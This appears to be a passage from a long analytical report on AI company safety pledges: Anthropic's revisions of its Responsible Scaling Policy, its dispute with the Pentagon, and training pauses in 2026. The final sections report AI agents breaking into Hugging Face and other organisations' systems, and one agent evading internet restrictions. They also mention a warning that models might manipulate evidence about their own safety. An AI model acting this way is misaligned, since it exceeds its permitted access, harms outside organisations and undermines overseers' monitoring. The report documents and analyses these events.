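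Outside that clause, the duty to stop was fairly specific. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". For a model already in use, it could adopt temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Without such measures, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It expected to need these stronger steps rarely. If its testers could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

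Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, would propose a change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect. The company had already dropped a smaller promise in this way. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025 because it considered it an unnecessary complication.

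### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the old requirements for future models are now industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to stop | Pause training or restrict deployment if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only "highly capable" models, and only in two situations that depend on competitors |
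| Careless competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it admits the risk and lobbies for regulation | No duty to delay unless Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Protection against theft by governments | Required at the higher AI research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Regular reporting | Summaries of test results when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |
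| Plans for stronger safeguards | Required standards, largely undefined above ASL-3 | Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
| Power to change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same |

The remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors. One applies when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and deployment until it can. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

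The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it does.

Neither duty applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no lead, and it could not say that all its rivals are safe. Under the old footnote, a careless competitor could also have released Anthropic from its safeguards, but Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception, admit the danger and lobby for regulation.

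Version 3.0 also changed the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards if it was uncertain about its own model. Anthropic now has no duty to delay if it is uncertain about its competitors, because both duties in version 3.0 require clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

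These conditions fit the inequality, because *G* is small when a company has a large lead or when its rivals are taking similar precautions. Anthropic has kept its duty to delay for the situations in which it would lose the least by delaying.

Anthropic also promised to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that the competitor has adopted significantly better ones, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund consider this promise valuable because it rewards companies that improve. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 measures, such as the automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do.

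### The thresholds for automated AI research

The old policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then need ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the most immediate dangers from models with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

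A model would cross the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, if it caused two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computing power. It estimated that in that period the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year, and improvements made after training contributed another factor of 3 a year. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, or 35² over two years, which Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000-fold. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop governments from stealing the weights, and it expected to need another affirmative case.

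Version 3.0 removes the entry-level threshold and the affirmative case it required, leaving a single threshold at the level of the old AI R&D-5. A model that doubled the pace of progress would probably be near the research-automation threshold, so the AI research requirements now begin at about the point where the stakes are highest.

The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

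Avoiding the AI R&D-4 threshold would not have spared Anthropic much, though. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so this lower threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. When it released Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. Such a report covers much of the same ground as an affirmative case. At this level, Anthropic dropped its duty to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. The harder requirement was protection against governments at the higher threshold.

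Anthropic still promises that, once a model reaches the new threshold, the company will run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work, have AI systems search the logs for problems, and test systematically whether Claude behaves as intended. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that neither outsiders nor insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe, with controls that bind even the chief executive. It also warns that by then AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, and may be able to manipulate it. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone, and writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

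Readers asked what doubling the pace of progress meant. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic explained that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so researchers who work twice as fast may not produce progress twice as fast. A threshold based on researcher productivity could therefore have been reached considerably earlier.

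### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the requirements for more advanced models without help from others.

Biological weapons illustrate the ambiguity. Claude models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it now thought this kind of evidence was too weak to persuade them.

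To show how hard the later requirements were to meet, Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". But Anthropic itself recommends security roughly at SL4, one level lower, for automated AI research. Although its old policy had warned that it might need more than ASL-4 security, the RAND quotation does not show that the next step was unachievable.

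Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argued for the change more fully in a blog post on the day Anthropic released the new version. He had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to devise this kind of policy in 2023, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models against governments by then, short of a pause that might last years or restrictions with a similar effect. He did not think such a slowdown would be a good idea for Anthropic.

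He argued that a pause by one company would do little good in the current political climate. Most people would think Anthropic was deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepted that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but did not trust anyone to define those circumstances in advance.

He also thought the old pledge was making Anthropic's risk assessments less honest, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could halt the company, which gave everyone involved a reason to conclude that it had not. He expected people to write more candidly about danger if a high risk estimate did not automatically stop their work. This is a serious objection to any pause pledge that relies on a company's own tests, but it could equally support having someone else run the tests.

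Karnofsky's best evidence for safety policies in general came from filters against weapons misuse. Stopping users from tricking Claude into helping them requires cooperation from research, product and sales staff, and from the partners who offer the model on their own platforms. He believed the policy had made these groups cooperate despite their other priorities. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Staff had built the filters but had no realistic plan for meeting the later security requirements.

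On this account, Anthropic removed the pledge because it expected to have to obey it. The pledge had worked while the required safeguards were manageable. Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it would have required much greater sacrifices, as the inequality predicts for a company that foresees a large *G*. Karnofsky would describe the choice differently, since he believes a pause would also have been bad for the world. But a company's interests easily affect its judgement of what is good for the world. One critic pointed out that Karnofsky stands to become very rich when Anthropic goes public, because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

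### What staff had told outsiders

Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of these policies and that he and METR had recommended escape clauses from the beginning. He regretted that the original text had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

A critic who had questioned Anthropic's conduct for years replied that its employees had encouraged this impression. He said they had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. They had presented the policy as a firm commitment he should hold Anthropic to, unlike vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI development. They had told him that the details might change as the company learned more, but never that the whole commitment depended on what other companies did. He exempted Karnofsky,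 who he said had been consistent.

Another critic called the change a broken promise and said people had relied on that promise when they chose careers. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. An Anthropic researcher whose earlier defence of the policy had resurfaced said critics had misread that defence. He said he had argued that the policy's text made clear when Anthropic would pause, not that the text would never change.

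The critics have the stronger argument about the original text. In 2023 Anthropic explicitly refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as a justification for its own. By 2025 it had added the broader escape clause, but only in a footnote. Anthropic still described the policy in that document's opening sentence as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Someone deciding whether to work there would probably have remembered that sentence rather than the footnote.

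But Anthropic did not breach the pledge. It followed the procedure for changing the policy and, in its own view, had not reached the point at which it would have had to stop. If the critic's account is right, employees wrongly described the pledge as binding on the board, when the board could rewrite it. Such informal assurances are hard to enforce because the employees who gave them had no authority over the text and the people who heard them had nothing in writing.

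### Revising the pledge openly

Williams and Freund describe their first reaction to version 3.0 as "rather negative". They feared that without the pause pledge Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models that posed unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would face intense public scrutiny and perhaps new regulation. An actual pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act.

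They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the escape clause meant that it had never fully promised to. They also found more value in the new reports and roadmap than they had at first. They identify three options for the company. It could have kept the pledge and paused when required, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think it "better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed".

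Anthropic's fourth option was to keep the pledge until it was about to bind and revise it then. Karnofsky considered this and did not think it would obviously have been wrong. It would have kept pressure on the company's security teams for longer and left time for politics to change. He preferred to act early because staff needed to know which safety work to do first and were already working on requirements he considered unrealistic. Acting early also let Anthropic present the change as a policy reform, a benefit he did not stress. A revision made with a dangerous model waiting for release would have looked much more like a breach.

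Williams and Freund's change of mind helps explain why openly revising a pledge can do a company little damage. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they lost little when it said it might not. People who had believed the pledge lost much more, and some told Anthropic that they no longer trusted its other commitments. A revision does the most damage when many of the people a company depends on believed the original promise.

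The two researchers still had several objections. If no company can be careful alone, as Anthropic reasoned, then it should campaign harder for regulation that binds every company, and they thought it was not doing enough. It could also have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also worried that the eleven other companies with safety frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, might follow its example and weaken their own but not add any new reports. OpenAI's second framework, published three months later, omitted its promise to stop developing a model at the "Critical" level. The timing fits this concern but does not show that Anthropic's decision influenced OpenAI's.

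### Counting the costs

A resignation letter citing the removal of the pledge would be the clearest evidence that it hurt Anthropic's ability to keep staff. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher whose departure attracted wide attention, resigned earlier in February, before Anthropic announced the new policy, so he was not responding to the announcement. Others may have left or turned down job offers because of the change without their reasons becoming public.

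In the documented reaction, people mostly voiced their concerns. Karnofsky reported a fair amount of internal discussion about whether the roadmap would push people as hard as the old commitments had. Anthropic's employees were freer to object than OpenAI's had been in early 2024. Anthropic promises in the policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and it lets them report suspected violations anonymously. These channels are of little use against a change that the board has lawfully approved, since there is no violation to report.

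**Customers.** Anthropic stated that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $14bn on 12 February, over $30bn on 6 April and over $47bn in May. It withdrew the pledge near the start of this period. If customers left over the withdrawal, growth in other sales more than made up for the lost revenue.

This growth does not show that the change cost Anthropic no sales. Demand for AI models was already rising quickly, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon won it public sympathy in the same weeks. Nobody can observe how much it would have sold if it had kept the pledge. If the change had cost it 5% of its sales by April, its annualised revenue without the change would have been about $31.6bn instead of $30bn. Losing $1.6bn a year would matter to any company, but the loss would not be visible in annualised revenue that was growing by billions of dollars a week.

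Revenue is also a poor measure of the reaction among staff or officials, who may respond more slowly. The pollution studies suggest that the loss of customers would be small, since a business that uses Claude to write software received the same product on 25 February as on the 23rd.

California's SB 53 required Anthropic, at most, to publish its reasons for the change, which the company did the same day. The law may not have required even this, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If SB 53 applies only to that document, it did not cover the pause pledge.

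European rules could be more demanding, and may limit how much freedom Anthropic gained. One of Karnofsky's critics pointed out that under the EU's code of practice, companies are already meant to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That resembles the old pledge, although the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

Anthropic saw priorities in Washington shifting towards competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety. Officials with those priorities had no obvious reason to punish a company for withdrawing a promise to slow down. At the time, the Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic for keeping a different promise.

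**Press and critics.** News outlets reported the withdrawal in February, while also covering the Pentagon dispute. Specialists paid attention for longer. Williams and Freund were still updating their analysis on 17 March, and Anthropic changed its wording in response to readers on 2 April, more than five weeks after the announcement. One change clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That may have reassured readers who thought the company had ruled out pausing, but it does not commit Anthropic to anything outsiders could enforce.

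The most visible harm to Anthropic was therefore a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. This could become a serious problem if it makes researchers harder to recruit, or if Anthropic later needs the public to believe another promise. Karnofsky thought a pause might last years, so the loss of trust would have had to be very large to change the decision.

### Were the new reports a price paid to critics?

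Anthropic took on new duties on the day it dropped its pause pledge, and Williams and Freund interpret them as compensation. The Risk Reports are the more substantial of these duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the risks of all its public models and of any internal model that poses significant additional risk, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also state the overall level of risk and explain why it believes the benefits justify it.

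If Anthropic relies on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to seek regulation. In that case the board and the Trust must approve the report; otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the full text, which should help them notice if the public version leaves out something important.

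The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", such as finding weaknesses in its own safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower a goal merely because it has missed it. By 2 April it had reached two of the goals by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were fairly modest, since launching a project is much easier than making it succeed.

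Critics can claim only part of the credit for these duties. Anthropic had found an earlier safeguards report useful in May 2025, and it had promised the sabotage reports before it announced version 3.0. Karnofsky wanted the roadmap because he thought it would direct safety work better than the old requirements. The law also required some of the same work. Williams and Freund note that the contents of a Risk Report seem broadly consistent with what California and the EU already expect companies to provide. But the summaries that companies send to California are confidential, so Anthropic adds something by publishing its reasoning.

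Outside review was the weakest part of the February policy. Anthropic had to obtain it only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company would decide whether both conditions applied and would choose the reviewer after consulting the board and the Trust. It had rules against conflicts of interest and was already running trial reviews that the policy did not require. Still, Williams and Freund complained that the new measures relied largely on what Anthropic reported about itself.

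Anthropic strengthened this part of the policy in April. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's summary, which does not give a reason for the change. The change addressed some of the criticism, and Anthropic gave up some control. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then and reached version 3.4 on 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). None of the updates described there between April and the end of May restored the duty to pause.

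Anthropic may have accepted more scrutiny of its decisions, through the Risk Reports, in exchange for more freedom to make them. A future report could describe a danger as unacceptably high and explain why Anthropic was deploying the model anyway. Williams and Freund expect this to provoke less of a reaction than deploying the same model in defiance of a pause pledge. Employees and officials would know more about the danger than they would have under the old policy, but they could no longer accuse the company of breaking a pledge to pause.

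## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon: a penalty for keeping a promise

On the day Anthropic removed its pause pledge, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop two other promises, which limited what the American military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. Officials had pressed OpenAI to honour its founding promises during its restructuring, but they punished Anthropic for keeping these two.

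### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's terms of use were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

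In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a scale that legislators never considered. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The limit on weapons could therefore lapse as the technology improves, while the limit on surveillance is closer to a matter of principle.

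In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Under pressure, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop two of them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

### The argument for elected authority

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have restricted the military little in practice, and the dispute was about who had the authority to set them.

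Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a software supplier's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worried about the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

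Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. This account particularly helped the government's case, because no commander would want to rely on a phone call to a supplier during an attack.

This is a strong reason to buy from someone else. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. It is a weaker reason to punish the company, because elected authorities set limits by passing laws, and American law generally lets a firm refuse a sale. The appeal to lawfulness also does not address Amodei's complaint about surveillance, which was that the law had not caught up.

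### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating its product as essential.

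Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". The next afternoon Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That ban would have covered a contractor that used Claude only for work unrelated to defence.

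Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. The Pentagon then told its departments to remove the company's products within 180 days.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

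| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Judgment | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

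In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. She struck down the first designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She noted that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The law concerns sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it.

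The Washington judges had been less sympathetic from the start. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September the majority held that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse tasks the contract allowed. There was a small precedent in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked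 with the government to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems more natural for a law against sabotage, since a supplier that announces its limits in the contract is not subverting anything.

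The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not revive the ban on other agencies using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

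### We Will Not Be Divided

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled *We Will Not Be Divided*. Hundreds signed, most of them from Google. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this would work only if employees did not know where their counterparts stood. They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse to permit domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight.

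The signatories had understood the problem. A company loses more by refusing if a rival is ready to take the contract, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. But the companies did not refuse together. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said the agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. A few days afterwards, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. The letter may have contributed to that change, but so may wider public criticism of the deal.

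OpenAI's staff had far more power in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave. The signatories of the 2026 letter were a minority and did not threaten to resign. A group of OpenAI and Google employees later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In San Francisco, 38 people working in AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

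### How customers responded

Consumers appear to have rewarded Anthropic. On the weekend after the ban, Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. A chart position reflects recent downloads relative to other apps, so it shows a burst of interest but not how many people paid for Claude or kept using it.

Business customers were more nervous. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with it. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Military contractors began to assess how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Anthropic submitted this evidence to the court and the government did not dispute it, but it mostly consists of worried inquiries rather than cancelled contracts.

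*C* can therefore work against a pledge when a company sells largely to businesses. Most of these customers probably did not object to limits on surveillance or weapons, but they feared what the government might do to Anthropic's business partners.

### The account

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100m a year, or about 0.7% of the $14bn in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in mid-February. The wider boycott was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence-related clients by 50–100%. That forecast assumed no court protection, and Lin's injunction suspended most of the measures within a month. Anthropic also had an incentive to stress the harm in court and play it down to customers. On 5 March, Amodei assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department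 of War* (2026) that the vast majority of them would be unaffected. By September, the company claimed that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but no court has established a figure.

**Regulatory goodwill.** Anthropic lost the trust of the Pentagon's leaders, but other officials soon wanted its help. In April it announced Mythos, a model skilled at finding weaknesses in software, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The Pentagon itself used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Officials can evidently be angry at a company and still need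 its product, although a company with a weaker product might not have recovered so quickly.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, while the designation was still in force, and raised $81.3bn, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price of $83. They had lost much of that gain by the next morning, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. New shares often fall after a first-day jump, so his remarks may have had little to do with the fall.

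**Staff and public support.** No published figures show whether the refusal helped Anthropic hire or keep people. Dropping the limits could well have driven some away, since Anthropic told the court that doing so would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic.

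Keeping the promise therefore seems to have cost Anthropic much less than the government threatened, largely because a judge intervened. Its leaders could not have counted on that when they refused. They risked losing billions to keep two contract terms, which is good evidence that a company will sometimes pay heavily for a pledge. They may have acted from conviction, from fear of how staff and the public would react if they gave in, or both.

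### How far the result applies to a pause pledge

The inequality for keeping a pledge assumed that officials would punish a breach. When they want the company to abandon the pledge, *R* falls to zero, and the company faces a new cost, *K*, for keeping its word. It then keeps the pledge only if

*p* × (*S* + *C*) > *G* + *K*

The invented firm would lose $50bn through staff and $20bn through customers if outsiders discovered that it had broken its pledge. With a one-half chance of discovery, its expected loss from breaking the pledge is now $35bn instead of $60bn. Keeping the pledge still costs it $20bn in delay, so an official penalty for keeping it of more than $15bn, or 1.5% of the firm's value, would lead the firm to break it.

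Anthropic's military limits were more specific and easier to check than a pause pledge would be. They named two uses, and anyone who saw the contract could tell whether the company had dropped the limits. A pause pledge depends on the company's own tests, which gives the company far more room to interpret it narrowly. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so outsiders could verify that the company had kept the limits in its contract, but not that the military followed them.

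The limits also put little burden on Anthropic before the Pentagon objected. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude, and Anthropic could go on training models and selling them to everyone else. *G* was small, and almost all the loss from keeping the limits came from *K*. With a pause, both *G* and *K* would be large, because it would stop the company's main business and give up research progress that officials may want.

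Public support for pausing a model would probably be weaker too. Many people who know nothing about AI dislike the idea of their government spying on them or letting machines decide whom to kill. The case for a pause, by contrast, rests on technical evidence about what the model might do, and customers would notice the delay straight away.

The courts would give only partial protection to a company that paused. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government but stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk even if the supplier's motives are honest. Neither court decided whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel an unwilling company to supply its model. Hegseth threatened to do this but never did, and a company considering a pause would have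 to take the threat seriously.

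## The 2026 staff letter, public resignations and company pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their training and testing in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI stopped more in September. Over the same months, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI development, and news of one researcher's resignation reached millions of people. Many employees clearly wanted more caution, but it is less clear whether they caused the pauses, because both companies had just discovered that their models were breaking into other organisations' computers.

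### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) identifies the models behind the agents as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

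At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI explained its first pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic explained its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

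| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | A restricted way to run code returned "fairly quickly"; OpenAI reviewed the other work case by case | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, after the attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure research environments and extend monitoring |
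| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At most five and a half weeks from the discovery of the attack | To gather evidence of alignment and set new security rules |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Parts of the development and release of its Astra model | Several weeks | Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | No end date for the outside tests by 31 August | The three breaches |
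| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | To review the environments and add monitoring |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An agent had evaded internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor results in alignment tests |

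Neither company stopped everything. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the summer, and some work on Astra went on under stricter security. OpenAI says the interruption still brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. OpenAI expects staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is more specific than most pause pledges, although outsiders cannot see the alerts.

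Anthropic's changes seem to have been smaller. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* makes this comparison about the training pause, but Anthropic disclosed too little to measure the difference. Anthropic had also begun moving staff before the summer, assigning about 150 product engineers, among others, to security, reliability and privacy from early April, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*.

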